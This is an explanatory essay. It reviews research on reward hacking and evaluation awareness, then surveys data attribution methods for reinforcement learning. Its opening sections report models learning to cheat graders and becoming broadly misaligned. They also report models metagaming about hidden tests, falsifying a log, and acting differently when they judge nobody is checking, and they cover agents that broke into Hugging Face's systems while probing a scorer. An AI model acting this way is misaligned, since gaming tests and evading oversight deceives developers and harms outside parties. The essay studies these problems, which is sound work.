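| Olmo 7B, first | 12.8% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 65.0% |
| Olmo 7B, second | 10.0% | 7.5% | 10.0% | 39.0% |
| Olmo 32B, first | 6.3% | 1.5% | 9.0% | 25.0% |
| Olmo 32B, second | 5.7% | 1.5% | 15.0% | 15.0% |

The 65% rate is alarming, but that one test accounts for more than four-fifths of the first run's average. The second run used the same recipe with a different random seed and had a rate of 39% on the same test. When Golechha and colleagues described the exploits in the prompt and told the models not to use them, all four models learned to cheat. The spread was again uneven, with almost none in the larger GPT-OSS model.

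The documents alone could have caused some of the misalignment. MacDiarmid and colleagues found no such effect, but in the reproduction two of the four models became more misaligned after reading about the exploits, before any reinforcement learning. The experiments show that learning to cheat can lead to other bad behaviour, but the extent depends heavily on the model and what it has read.

### Is the grader to blame, or the setting?

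One could accept all of this and still argue that the damage comes from a grader that rewards cheating, as in the boat race, rather than from unrealistic training. On this view, an artificial task with a sound grader would be harmless.

In the reproduction, Golechha and colleagues tested this by running the same training on the same artificial problems with the exploits disabled. Olmo 32B, trained on the documents, was significantly more misaligned when the exploits worked. The sandbox and the competition problems were the same in both versions, so they can't explain the difference. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, reports a similar result. OpenAI trained reasoning models with graders that rewarded either accurate or inaccurate answers, and rewarding inaccurate ones produced misalignment in many unrelated areas.

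I find this persuasive for the cheating, but it doesn't settle everything.

Olmo 7B drifted slightly towards misalignment even with the exploits disabled, which makes its increase in misalignment harder to interpret. Inoculation prompting is a bigger difficulty because it changes only what the model is told and leaves the faulty grader in place, so if it works, the grader's fault can't be the whole cause. Anthropic found that it worked. Golechha and colleagues got a less clear result when they tried six versions of the prompt on Olmo 7B, and on two of the tests misalignment was highest under inoculation prompts.

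A faulty grader can also do more harm in a sandbox than in a real workplace. An employee who fakes a test result may fool the test, but then a customer complains. In a sandbox, nothing later corrects the grader's score, and training repeats the mistake thousands of times. A better grader would fix this fault, but a model may also learn from artificial tasks that there is nearly always a grader.

### Learning to look for the test

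*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers usually measure it by looking for statements such as "this looks like a test" in the reasoning the model writes before answering, so they can miss awareness that the model doesn't put into words.

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) reports how often o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, mentioned being tested for alignment during part of its training. This part was meant to improve the model's abilities and came before any safety training. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, found that the share of responses mentioning such testing rose from 2% to 20.6% on tests of whether the model would deceive or sabotage, although the model had not trained on tests of that kind. On tests of ability, the share stayed at zero.

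A broader habit, which OpenAI calls *metagaming*, grew on both kinds of test. It is reasoning about how someone will score or monitor a task when the task itself doesn't mention it. In an impossible coding task, for example, the model wrote about hidden tests that might run after it submitted its answer. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in one scenario metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning hardly changed. The model also didn't get much better at telling tests from real use when asked directly, so it seems to have become more inclined to bring the subject up.

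Successful cheating stayed very rare throughout this training, and OpenAI found none of the emergent misalignment that Anthropic had described. This suggests graders that reward cheating are not the only cause of metagaming. Even with an accurate grader, working out what the grader rewards can help a model score well on an ambiguous task. But OpenAI did not train a comparison model on more realistic tasks, so the result links the rise in metagaming more firmly to reinforcement learning than to artificial tasks.

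A language model whose every training task has a grader is in much the same position as the CoinRun agent. It can learn either to do what the user needs or to do what the grader rewards, and both can produce the same behaviour as long as the grader is accurate and present. The behaviour differs when the model concludes that nobody is checking, which can also happen outside tests. OpenAI gives the example of a model that might infer that nobody will review its actions because privacy rules limit what the company stores.

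Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the situations it classifies as tests and in 20% of all others. If it classifies 90% of the actual tests correctly, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%. If it classifies only 5% of real jobs as tests, its rate in real use is about 19%. The model would look fairly safe to the developer, and running more of the same tests would only make the 2.9% estimate more precise.

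It is less certain whether real models behave like this, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed. One group it reviews found that stated awareness of being tested had little effect on how open reasoning models behaved. Another found that it made the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests on a safety benchmark. When Apollo and OpenAI altered models' reasoning about being tested, the rate of covert misbehaviour changed. The paper also describes models that never mentioned a test but scored as safer after training on documents about how evaluations work. Reading their reasoning would not reveal this effect.

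Safety training doesn't clearly solve the problem either. In a scenario that gave o3 an incentive to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of responses between the end of this training and release, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet say whether the model learned better motives or stopped writing down its reasoning about the grader. In a different scenario, where a high score would count against the model's release, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned responses rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

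### What the Hugging Face reports add

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking skills. Fortune (2026) reported that month that the agents seemed to be after the answers. But in August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents instead seemed to want mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked.

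Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible by mistake, so they looked for a general way to get a passing score without a real solution. They also believed that the scorer would read the record of their work to check that they had found the answer in the intended way. METR understands that OpenAI had never built that check. Hundreds of agents were therefore working around a grader that they had partly imagined, which resembles the case of o3 and its hidden tests.

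The resemblance doesn't prove a common cause. Nobody has compared these agents with otherwise identical ones trained on different tasks, and impossible assignments might lead many kinds of agent to focus on the scorer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the agents' actions were misaligned with the goals of their tasks. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI traced the behaviour back to its research environment more than two months before the attack. That shows when the behaviour appeared, but not which training produced it. METR did not investigate the earlier incidents in training.

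OpenAI's technical report lists reinforcement learning among the areas the company plans to change. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside investigators to examine whether specific training runs reinforced the misbehaviour in such incidents.

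## What makes an experience responsible for an action?

Saying that a training run or a single record reinforced some misbehaviour means claiming that the agent would have behaved differently without it. Researchers test this claim for a record by removing the record from training and checking whether the agent still acts the same way. But there is more than one way to remove a record from an agent's history, and two reasonable ways can give opposite answers.

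### Two questions that sound similar

A *saliency map* marks the parts of an agent's current input that affected its decision. For agents that play from the screen, it shows how much each pixel contributed (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021, *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*). *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) makes these maps by obscuring a small region of the frame and measuring how much the network's output changes.

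For the car that learned to brake when its dashboard light was on, a saliency map might show that the policy relies on the light, but not which logged drives led it to do so. An investigator makes the map by changing the input while keeping the network fixed. To trace the decision to training data, she changes what the network trained on and compares the resulting decisions on the same input.

*Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022) defines *credit assignment* as the problem of working out how much each action contributed to an outcome. If the delivery robot turns left, then right, and finds the charger, the problem is to work out how much of the reward is due to the left turn. The training algorithm needs an estimate of this for every update, and the advantage is one such estimate. Attribution is done after training, to find the earlier trips that made the robot turn left.

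In the small building example, a correct left turn at the first junction can get a negative advantage because the robot takes a wrong turn later. If the trained robot goes right at the first junction, this record is partly responsible, even though the left turn it describes was correct. The fault was in the credit assignment, and attribution could help find it.

### The leave-one-out effect

An investigator first has to choose a number to explain, the *target function* *f*. It could be the log-probability of a left turn at the first junction. If θ_D stands for the policy's parameters after training on dataset *D*, the *leave-one-out effect* of a record *z* is

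$$\mathrm{LOO}(z) = f(\theta_D) - f(\theta_{D\setminus z})$$

Here *D*∖*z* is the dataset without *z*. A positive effect means the record raised the target. If the robot turns left with probability 0.8 after training on the full dataset and 0.6 after training without the record, the effect is ln 0.8 − ln 0.6 ≈ +0.29.

The formula requires a new training run for every record, so practical methods estimate the result instead. Randomness would be a problem even with unlimited computing power, because two runs on identical data usually end with slightly different policies. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *RL-IF* that removing one record often changes the final policy very little, while the results of retraining vary a lot. To check their estimates on two simulated robots, they removed 4,096 records at a time and retrained 32 times for each removed set.

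Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026), in *D'BEAST*, avoid this noise by studying a simulated car that learns with a table of Q-values. They replay its training log in the original order, skip the updates they want to remove, and get the altered table exactly. They point out that the replay doesn't capture how a car retrained without those updates would have explored differently, or how the rule-based teacher that sometimes took over would have stepped in at different moments.

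### Three choices in every attribution question

Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, argues that papers in this field often use similar words for different questions. To specify a question fully, a researcher has to make three independent choices: what to remove, what happens to the data collected afterwards, and which quantity to explain.

The unit removed might be a record, a whole trajectory, or one *occurrence*, meaning a single use of a record in training. With a replay buffer, an early record may take part in thousands of updates. Removing the record cancels all of them, while removing an occurrence cancels only one. Rege prefers occurrences for agents that collect their own data, because the same experience can affect an agent differently early in training than near the end.

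Removal also needs a definition. In Rege's version, the event still happens but the agent doesn't learn from it. If the robot dented its bumper on that trip, the dent stays. Other versions remove less. Irfan and colleagues, for instance, sometimes keep an event and delete only its penalty.

The quantity could be the probability of one action, the final policy's return, or something about a half-trained agent. Here is how four papers choose:

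| Work | What it removes | Later data | What it explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irfan and colleagues | Chosen updates in a log | Stay the same | Which action has the highest value |
| Hu and colleagues | A record in the latest buffer | Not followed beyond the current round | An action or the return at a nearby stage of training |
| Liu and colleagues | One use of a record | Collected again | A substitute for the final policy's return |
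| Rege | One use of a record | Collected again | Any function of the final agent |

### Two versions of the future

When an experience is removed from an offline agent's training, it makes no difference whether later data is held fixed or allowed to change, because the log is already fixed. An online agent that misses one update may act differently in its next episode and see different data from then on.

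Let *h* be everything that happened up to and including the record in question, and let *c* be one possible sequence of later data. Write θ(*h*,*c*) for the final parameters after normal training on both, and θ⁻(*h*,*c*) for the final parameters if the agent skips the update from that record. The *fixed-future counterfactual* compares the two on the same later data:

$$E_{\text{fixed}}(c) = f(\theta(h,c)) - f(\theta^-(h,c))$$

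The *re-collected-future counterfactual* lets the changed agent gather its own later data. Let *P*(*c*|*h*) be the probability of each future for the normal agent and *P*⁻(*c*|*h*) the probability for the agent that skipped the update. Then

$$E_{\text{re}} = \sum_c P(c\mid h)\,f(\theta(h,c)) \;-\; \sum_c P^-(c\mid h)\,f(\theta^-(h,c))$$

Rege calls the fixed-future version *replay* (unrelated to a replay buffer) and the version that lets the future change *intervention*. Both keep the past up to the record exactly as it was. Keeping everything after the record as well would leave only replay, and if the investigator kept less of the past, she would no longer be asking about this particular record.

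Rege's decomposition theorem connects the two. The paper proves it for a small change in how strongly the agent learns from the record. For complete removal, one can get the same split by adding and subtracting the sum of *P*(*c*|*h*) *f*(θ⁻(*h*,*c*)):

$$E_{\text{re}} = \sum_c P(c\mid h)\,E_{\text{fixed}}(c) \;+\; \sum_c \left[P(c\mid h) - P^-(c\mid h)\right] f(\theta^-(h,c))$$

The first sum is the fixed-future effect averaged over all the futures the normal agent might have had. The second sum accounts for the shift in later data. It is zero if the record doesn't change what the agent later collects, or if every future would lead to the same value of *f*.

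### When the two answers have opposite signs

The shift can be large enough to reverse the answer. Rege proves this with a two-armed *bandit*, a task in which the agent repeatedly picks one of two options and sees whether it gives a reward.

Suppose the delivery robot chooses between two chargers. Charger A always works and charger B works 95% of the time. The policy is a single number *p*, the probability of choosing A. After each trip with reward *r*, the robot changes *p* according to

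$$\mathrm{logit}(p') = \mathrm{logit}(p) + \eta\, r \times \begin{cases} 1/p & \text{if it chose A}\\ -1/(1-p) & \text{if it chose B}\end{cases}$$

where logit(*p*) = ln(*p*/(1−*p*)) and η is the learning rate. Dividing by the probability of the choice means that a reward for an unlikely choice moves the policy further.

The robot starts with *p* = 1/4, so the logit is −ln 3. On its first trip it happens to choose A and gets a reward of 1. The learning rate is (ln 3)/4 ≈ 0.27, and dividing it by 1/4 gives a step of ln 3, which brings the logit to 0 and *p* to 1/2. If the robot skips the update, *p* stays at 1/4. Either way, it then makes one more trip, with a learning rate of 2, and training ends. The target function is the final value of *p*.

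| Second trip | Chance with the first update | Chance without it | Final *p* with it | Final *p* without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A works | 50% | 25% | 0.982 | 0.999 |
| B works | 47.5% | 71.25% | 0.018 | 0.023 |
| B fails | 2.5% | 3.75% | 0.500 | 0.250 |

In the top row, the robot that skipped the first update ends up *more* likely to choose A. Its *p* was only 1/4 going into the second trip, so the reward for choosing A counted as a bigger surprise and changed the policy more. The first update also lowers the final *p* slightly if B works, and raises it only if B fails. Averaged using the normal agent's probabilities, the fixed-future effect is −0.004, so the robot's lucky first trip to A seems to have made it slightly less likely to choose A.

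When the changed robot makes its own second trip without the first update, it goes to A only a quarter of the time. If it finds B working instead, it ends up choosing B almost always. Its average final *p* is 0.275, compared with 0.512 for the normal robot, so the re-collected-future effect is +0.237. This decomposes into −0.004 from the fixed futures and +0.241 from the shift in later data.

These numbers are for complete removal. The small reweighting that Rege analyses gives −0.012 and +0.246 per unit of weight in the same case, so the reversal occurs under both definitions.

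This mechanism differs from the one in the paper's main text, where an agent picks the worse option, gets no reward and therefore switches to the better one. That can't happen under the paper's update rule, which multiplies the step by the reward, so a reward of zero leaves the policy unchanged. The proof in the appendix starts from a reward of 1, as here, and is valid.

The reversal is fragile. If B worked 90% of the time, the fixed-future effect would be +0.002 and the signs would agree. The size of the effect also depends on the choice of target. An increase of 0.237 in *p* raises the robot's expected reward on its next trip by only 0.012, because B is nearly as good as A. The example proves that a fixed-future score can have the wrong sign, but it doesn't establish how often this happens in practice.

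### When logs are enough

Studying the fixed futures more thoroughly can't always replace re-collecting data. Rege imagines an investigator who knows the probability of every possible future for the normal agent, and how the final agent would change in each of them if it had learned more or less from the record. Even this investigator can't always work out the re-collected-future effect.

The proof uses worlds that look the same until the agent changes. The agent has an internal number that is 0 after a normal first update and −1 if it skips the update. It then sees an outcome of 0 or 1, and its final state is a copy of that outcome. When the internal number is 0, each outcome has a 50% chance in every world. If the outcome is held fixed, skipping the update doesn't change the final state, so all the fixed-future effects are zero.

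But the worlds differ in how the outcome depends on the internal number. At −1, the chance of an outcome of 1 might fall to 12% in one world, giving the first update an effect of +0.38, and rise to 88% in the other, giving it an effect of −0.38. No amount of data about the normal agent could distinguish the two worlds, because its outcomes have the same probabilities in both.

This can't happen if the agent affects its later data only through the actions it takes. A floor is equally slippery for two robots that make the same movement, whatever their networks contain. If the investigator also knows the update rule and the probability the policy gives to each action, she can calculate how likely the changed agent would have been to produce any given future:

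$$\frac{P^-(c\mid h)}{P(c\mid h)} = \prod_{k>t} \frac{\pi^-_k(a_k\mid s_k)}{\pi_k(a_k\mid s_k)}$$

The record is at step *t*, and the product runs over the steps after it. At each of those steps, π_k is the normal agent's policy and π⁻_k is the policy of the agent that skipped the update. Everything that depends on the world cancels out. In the charger example, the ratio is 0.25/0.5 = 1/2 for a second trip to A and 0.75/0.5 = 3/2 for a second trip to B. Weighting the final values of *p* without the update by these ratios gives 0.275 again, without any new trips.

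The method also needs *overlap*, meaning the normal agent must have had some chance of producing every future the changed agent could produce. If an agent always takes its highest-rated action, this condition fails as soon as the missing update would have changed its choice. The target function must also be computable from the logs. An action's probability is computable because it depends only on the policy, but the return of a policy nobody has run may not be.

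These conditions are reasonable for many games and simulators, but they can fail when something outside the log responds to the agent. For example, a training programme might privately test the agent and pick its next tasks by a rule the investigator doesn't know.

Even when the conditions hold, the result depends on the investigator knowing how likely each log is, and a developer often has only one log. Long logs make the problem worse because the ratios multiply. If the changed agent were 5% more likely to take each of 200 logged actions, that log would get a weight of about 17,000, and a few such logs could dominate the average.

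### Why small learning rates help

In the charger example, the second learning rate was 2, which let a single trip almost determine the policy. With a rate of 0.1, the fixed-future effect is +0.222 and the re-collected-future effect is +0.248. An investigator could use either effect.

Rege proves a general limit for two-armed bandits. Suppose *p* always stays between *m* and 1−*m*, every learning rate is the same and no larger than *m*/(1−*m*), and *n* rounds follow the record. Then the difference between the re-collected-future effect and the average fixed-future effect is at most

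$$\frac{L\,n^2\,\eta^2}{16\,m^3}$$

where *L* is the steepest slope of the target function. Like the theorem, this applies to small changes in the record's weight.

The learning rate η appears squared because the shift in later data matters only if the record changes the agent's later choices and those choices change the final policy. Both changes are roughly proportional to η, so halving η divides the limit by four. The record's direct effect usually only halves, so the fixed-future answer becomes relatively more accurate.

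However, the limit also grows with the square of *n*, so halving the learning rate and training for twice as many rounds doesn't lower it. The limit is also very loose when the policy is nearly certain of its choices, because *m* is then tiny. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, and Liu and colleagues find that the shift matters in some environments and hardly at all in others.

### Records that act together

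Adding up the scores of individual records can overestimate or underestimate their effect as a group.

Suppose the robot avoids a corridor if its log contains at least one slip there, and the log contains three. Removing any one slip doesn't change the robot's behavior, because each of the other two is enough to make it avoid the corridor. All three slips therefore have a leave-one-out effect of zero, even though removing all of them makes the robot use the corridor again.

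The same thing happens outside reinforcement learning. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) observes that when two copyright owners hold nearly identical works, both get scores close to zero. In a toy dataset from *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026), only the one point without close neighbours gets a score. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model where one example of each kind is enough, every leave-one-out effect is exactly zero once there are two of each kind.

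Training-data bias can be hard to find by removing one record at a time. A simulator with the wrong friction, for example, repeats the same error in every episode, so removing one record of it may have no visible effect.

Adding up individual effects can also overstate their combined effect. The Q-learning robot needed two successful trips to raise the estimate for its first turn from 0 to 1/4. If either trip were missing, the estimate would still be 0, so each trip has a leave-one-out effect of 1/4. These effects add up to 1/2, but removing both trips lowers the estimate by only 1/4.

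The *Shapley value*, from game theory, is one way to make the scores add up. It is the average change a record causes when it is added, taken over every possible order of adding the records. Each of the three slips comes before the other two in a third of the orders, so each gets a third of the credit. Each of the two trips gets 1/8. But a record's Shapley value doesn't predict what happens if that record is removed. The robot would still avoid the corridor after losing one slip. An exact calculation also needs a result for every subset of the data, and even 20 records have over a million subsets.

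Many methods estimate a group's influence by adding up its members' individual scores. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) points out that this additivity comes from the approximation these methods use, and that the true effect of retraining needn't be additive. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) found that such sums correlated surprisingly well with the real effects of removing groups from several datasets, even where the two differed greatly in size. They also showed that this correlation isn't guaranteed. According to the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a group of related samples often has a much larger effect than its members' scores suggest. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (2022) proves that the average effect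 of deleting a group is the sum of the individual influences plus a leftover term, so the sum is accurate only when that term is small.

For each of 47 decisions made by a simulated car, Irfan and colleagues looked for the smallest set of bad experiences that would change the decision if the experiences, or only their penalties, were removed. One experience was enough for 25 of the decisions, and the others needed a group. The researchers considered only likely groups, such as bad experiences recorded in the same state, because trying every group would be impossible when a log of a million records contains about 500 billion pairs.

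## How can influence be estimated without retraining?

Measuring every leave-one-out effect exactly takes one training run per record. For a log of 100,000 records and one-hour runs, that is 100,000 hours, or more than eleven years.

Because identical runs can also give different results, one run per record isn't enough. Suppose deleting a record changes the target function by a tenth of its standard deviation between runs. The investigator needs about 800 runs with the record and 800 without it for the change to be twice its standard error. She can use the same 800 full runs for every record, but the runs with a record deleted would take 80 million hours in total, or over 9,000 years. Practical methods therefore replace most of these runs with calculations on gradients.

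### Influence functions

Influence functions come from 1970s statistics. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them to machine learning. The method changes a sample's weight very slightly, rather than deleting the sample, and calculates how far the best parameters move.

Let *L*(*z*,θ) be the loss, a measure of the model's error on sample *z*. Training minimises *R*(θ), the average loss over *n* samples, and reaches its minimum at θ̂. If *z* gets a small extra weight ε, the gradient at the new minimum θ_ε must be zero:

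$$\nabla R(\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\theta_\epsilon) = 0$$

At the old minimum, the gradient of *R* was zero. A short distance Δ away it is about *H*Δ, where *H*, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of *R*. It describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Substituting this gives *H*Δ + ε∇*L*(*z*,θ̂) ≈ 0, so Δ ≈ −ε*H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*,θ̂). Deleting the sample means setting ε to −1/*n*. Multiplying by the gradient of the target function *f* then gives an estimate of the leave-one-out effect:

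$$f(\theta_D) - f(\theta_{D\setminus z}) \approx -\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

Suppose the delivery robot has a single parameter, its estimate of how long a trip takes. It has made trips of 10, 10, 10 and 30 minutes and minimises half the squared error, so its best estimate is the mean, 15. The Hessian is 1 and the gradient for the long trip is 15 − 30 = −15. The formula gives 15/4 = 3.75 minutes as the amount this trip raised the estimate. Deleting the trip lowers the mean from 15 to 10, so the true effect is 5 minutes.

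In this example the true effect is always *n*/(*n*−1) times the estimated one, so the error is very small in a large dataset. It becomes large again when the investigator deletes a large group. If she deletes half the trips, the individual estimates add up to only half the true effect. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) adds a second-order term for such cases, which improved the estimates for linear models.

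The Hessian also accounts for most of the computation. For a network with a million parameters, it has a trillion entries. Forming and inverting it takes on the order of *np*² + *p*³ operations for *n* training samples and *p* parameters. Koh and Liang avoid building it by estimating the vector *H*⁻¹∇*f* from products of the Hessian with other vectors, each of which takes about as much computation as a gradient. They do this once per target, and each training sample then needs only its own gradient and a dot product. The total computation is similar to a few passes over the data.

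In one experiment, Koh and Liang deliberately biased a set of hospital records from 20,000 diabetic patients. The set included 24 children under ten, three of whom had been readmitted. They deleted the records of 20 children who hadn't been readmitted, so that three of the remaining four had. A simple classifier trained on the remaining data then made wrong predictions for many other children. When Koh and Liang calculated influences on one of these errors, the four children each had 30 to 40 times as much influence as the next patient. Inspecting the model's parameters would not have made the problem obvious, since 14 of its 127 inputs had larger coefficients than the one marking children. This was a favourable test, though, because the model was simple and the bias involved only four training records.

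### What the formula measures in a neural network

The derivation assumes that the loss has one minimum and that training has reached it. Koh and Liang's classifier for handwritten digits met both conditions, and the predicted effects closely matched the results of retraining. They also tested a small neural network that had not finished training. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was still 0.86, but they retrained the network from its existing parameters rather than from scratch.

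*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) gives three reasons why the influence-function formula may not match the result of retraining a neural network. First, a network can have many equally good solutions, and retraining from scratch may reach a different one, whereas the formula only describes small movements around the current one. Second, the formula requires inverting the Hessian, which often isn't possible for a neural network. Damping, the usual remedy, adds a constant to the Hessian's diagonal, which has the same effect as penalising any movement away from the current parameters. Third, if training stopped early, retraining for longer changes the network in ways unrelated to the deleted sample.

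In their experiments, these three differences accounted for most of the mismatch with retraining. The errors from the straight-line approximation and from estimating *H*⁻¹∇*f* were at least ten times smaller for most networks. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions are fairly accurate estimates of what would happen if the current network adjusted to the removal of a sample while keeping its parameters and other predictions close to what they are now. This is different from the effect of leave-one-out retraining. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) similarly finds that the estimates predict the result of a short period of further training and become less accurate as that training continues.

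This is a good defence of influence functions for some purposes, such as finding mislabelled samples. It is less helpful to an investigator who wants to know whether an agent would have misbehaved without a certain record. Suppose two routes are equally good, and the first few records determine which one the network settles on. Small adjustments to the finished network won't move it to the other route, so those records may get low scores even if the network would have settled on the other route without them.

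### TracIn

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) follows the training steps instead of examining only the final network. If a step uses a single sample, that sample is responsible for the whole change in the target function at that step. A sample's ideal score is the sum of these changes over all the steps that used it. The scores of all the samples then add up to the total change over training.

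Calculating these changes exactly would mean evaluating the target before and after every step. For a small step, the change in *f* is approximately its gradient multiplied by the change in the parameters. With plain gradient descent, the parameters change by −η_t∇*L*, where η_t is the learning rate at step *t*. This gives the TracIn score:

$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z) = -\sum_{t:\,z\ \mathrm{used}} \eta_t\,\nabla f(\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(\theta_t,z)$$

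When a step uses a batch, each sample gets the part of the sum that comes from its own gradient.

For example, suppose a policy with one parameter θ chooses action 1 with probability 1/(1+*e*^−θ), and otherwise action 0. At θ = 0, each action has probability 1/2. The target is the log-probability of action 1, whose gradient at this point is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. The gradient of the log-probability of action 0 is −0.5.

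The policy makes one update on three records with a learning rate of 0.1. Each record contributes its advantage times the gradient of the log-probability of its action, and the update adds these contributions without dividing by three. The first record's contribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1. Multiplying this by the learning rate and the target's gradient gives 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05.

| Action | Advantage | Push on θ | TracIn score | Leave-one-out effect |
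|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | +1.00 | +0.0500 | +0.0506 |
| 1 | −1 | −0.50 | −0.0250 | −0.0244 |
| 0 | +0.5 | −0.25 | −0.0125 | −0.0123 |

The second record has a negative score because action 1 turned out worse than average. The third record's score is negative because it makes action 0 more likely and so action 1 less likely. The scores add up to a predicted change of 0.0125 in the log-probability. The update moves θ to 0.025 and raises the log-probability by about 0.0124.

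The predicted change in loss is close to the true change only when the step is small. With a learning rate of 10, the predicted change would be 1.25, which would imply an impossible probability of about 1.75, while the true change would be 0.61. Training usually takes small steps. On a handwritten-digit network, Garima and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the predicted and actual changes at each step.

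TracIn needs no Hessian, but its formula uses the network's parameters at every training step. In practice, developers save a few copies of the network during training, called checkpoints, and calculate one gradient per sample at each. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that this approximation can reduce accuracy. When Garima and colleagues looked for mislabelled photographs, they picked out more deer and frogs with an early checkpoint and more trucks with a later one. A single checkpoint from the middle of training was a better guide to the full score than the last one, because gradients are small by the end.

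TracIn has an advantage over leave-one-out when the same bias appears in many records, because it scores each record for the updates it took part in. For example, the three corridor slips described earlier each have a leave-one-out effect of zero, but TracIn gives each of them a score.

However, TracIn doesn't account for how later training changes the effect of an update. Suppose the robot now updates its estimated trip time after every trip, moving the estimate a tenth of the way towards the new time. A 30-minute trip raises the estimate from 15 to 16.5 minutes. After fifty more trips, only 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, of that change remains. Leaving out the 30-minute trip would then change the estimate by about half a second, but the trip's TracIn score is still 1.5 minutes. For this reason, Liu and colleagues object that products of gradients have no clear counterfactual meaning.

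### TRAK

TRAK (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) again uses the trained network, but with a much smaller Hessian. It relies on logistic regression, a simple classifier for which statisticians already had a good formula for the effect of leaving out one training example.

A straight-line approximation around the trained parameters turns the network into a logistic regression in which each sample's gradient serves as its input. These gradients have one number for every parameter, so TRAK multiplies them by a random matrix to compress them to *k* numbers. Such a compression approximately preserves the dot products between gradients. The score of sample *i* is

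$$\tau_i = \phi^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i)$$

Here φ is the compressed gradient of the target, φ_i is the compressed gradient of the sample's output, and Φ is a matrix with one row φ_i for each training sample. The matrix in the middle replaces the Hessian but has only *k* rows and columns. If *k* is 2,000, it has four million entries, regardless of the network's size. The number *p_i* is the probability the model gives the sample's correct answer, so samples the model confidently gets right receive little weight.

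TRAK averages these terms over several models trained on random parts of the data, because a single model's scores would partly reflect its random seed. It then shrinks the scores and sets the smallest ones to zero. The averaging requires some retraining, but a handful of models can replace thousands. In Park and colleagues' tests on several image and text tasks, TRAK matched the best existing method with less than a hundredth of the computation on average.

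*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) analyses how much accuracy these shortcuts lose. The error from the straight-line approximation can be as large as the influence itself, so TRAK doesn't preserve the exact ranking of samples. It still separates samples with large influences from those with small ones, provided the compression isn't too severe.

This was tested on a classifier with 200 parameters by comparing each sample's influence on itself with its influence on an unrelated point. For each version of the score, the 5th percentile of the self-influence values was divided by the 95th percentile of the influences on unrelated points. A ratio above 1 means the two groups are mostly separate.

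| Version of the score | Ratio |
|---|---|
| True influence | 1.66 |
| Straight-line approximation only | 1.49 |
| TRAK, gradients compressed to 75% | 1.42 |
| TRAK, compressed to 50% | 1.11 |
| TRAK, compressed to 25% | 0.89 |
| TRAK, compressed to 10% | 0.42 |

Compressing a network with a hundred million parameters to a few thousand numbers is far more severe than any of these. TRAK may still work on such a network, since the safe amount of compression depends on the model, but the main theorems don't cover this case because they assume fewer parameters than training samples.

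### Data Shapley

*Data Shapley* (2019) applies the Shapley value to training data. Let *V*(*S*) be the performance of a model trained on the subset *S* of the dataset *D*. The value of sample *i* is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}} \frac{V(S\cup\{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

The difference in the numerator is the change in *V* when the sample is added to one subset. The formula averages this difference over all subsets of the same size, then over the sizes. An investigator can replace *V* with the target function to explain one action instead of overall performance.

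The argument for this formula is fairness. *Data Shapley* shows that, up to a constant factor, only the Shapley value meets three conditions: a sample that never changes the result gets zero, two samples that always contribute equally get equal values, and the values for two separate tests add up to the value for both together. The formula also works for models that can't provide gradients or haven't reached an optimum.

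Calculating Shapley values exactly is usually impractical for all but tiny datasets, so *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (Jia, Dao et al., 2019) proposes faster approximations. The usual shortcut is to shuffle the samples, add them one at a time, retrain after each addition and average the results over many shuffles. With 1,000 records and 100 shuffles, this would take 100,000 training runs, so the basic version saves nothing over leave-one-out.

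### Checking an estimate

A method's top samples can look relevant without having affected the model, so inspecting them is not enough to check the method. Park and colleagues therefore introduced the *linear datamodeling score* (LDS), which tests whether a method can predict the results of retraining.

They draw 100 random subsets, each half the size of the training set, and train five models on each. For every subset *S_j*, they average the target function over its five models. The prediction is the sum of the scores τ of the samples in the subset. The LDS is the rank correlation ρ between the results and the predictions:

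$$\mathrm{LDS} = \rho\Big(\{f(\theta_{S_j})\}_j,\ \Big\{\sum_{i\in S_j}\tau_i\Big\}_j\Big)$$

A score of 1 means the method put all the subsets in the right order, and 0 means it did no better than chance. The check needs 500 models, but the same models can be reused to test any number of methods on any number of targets.

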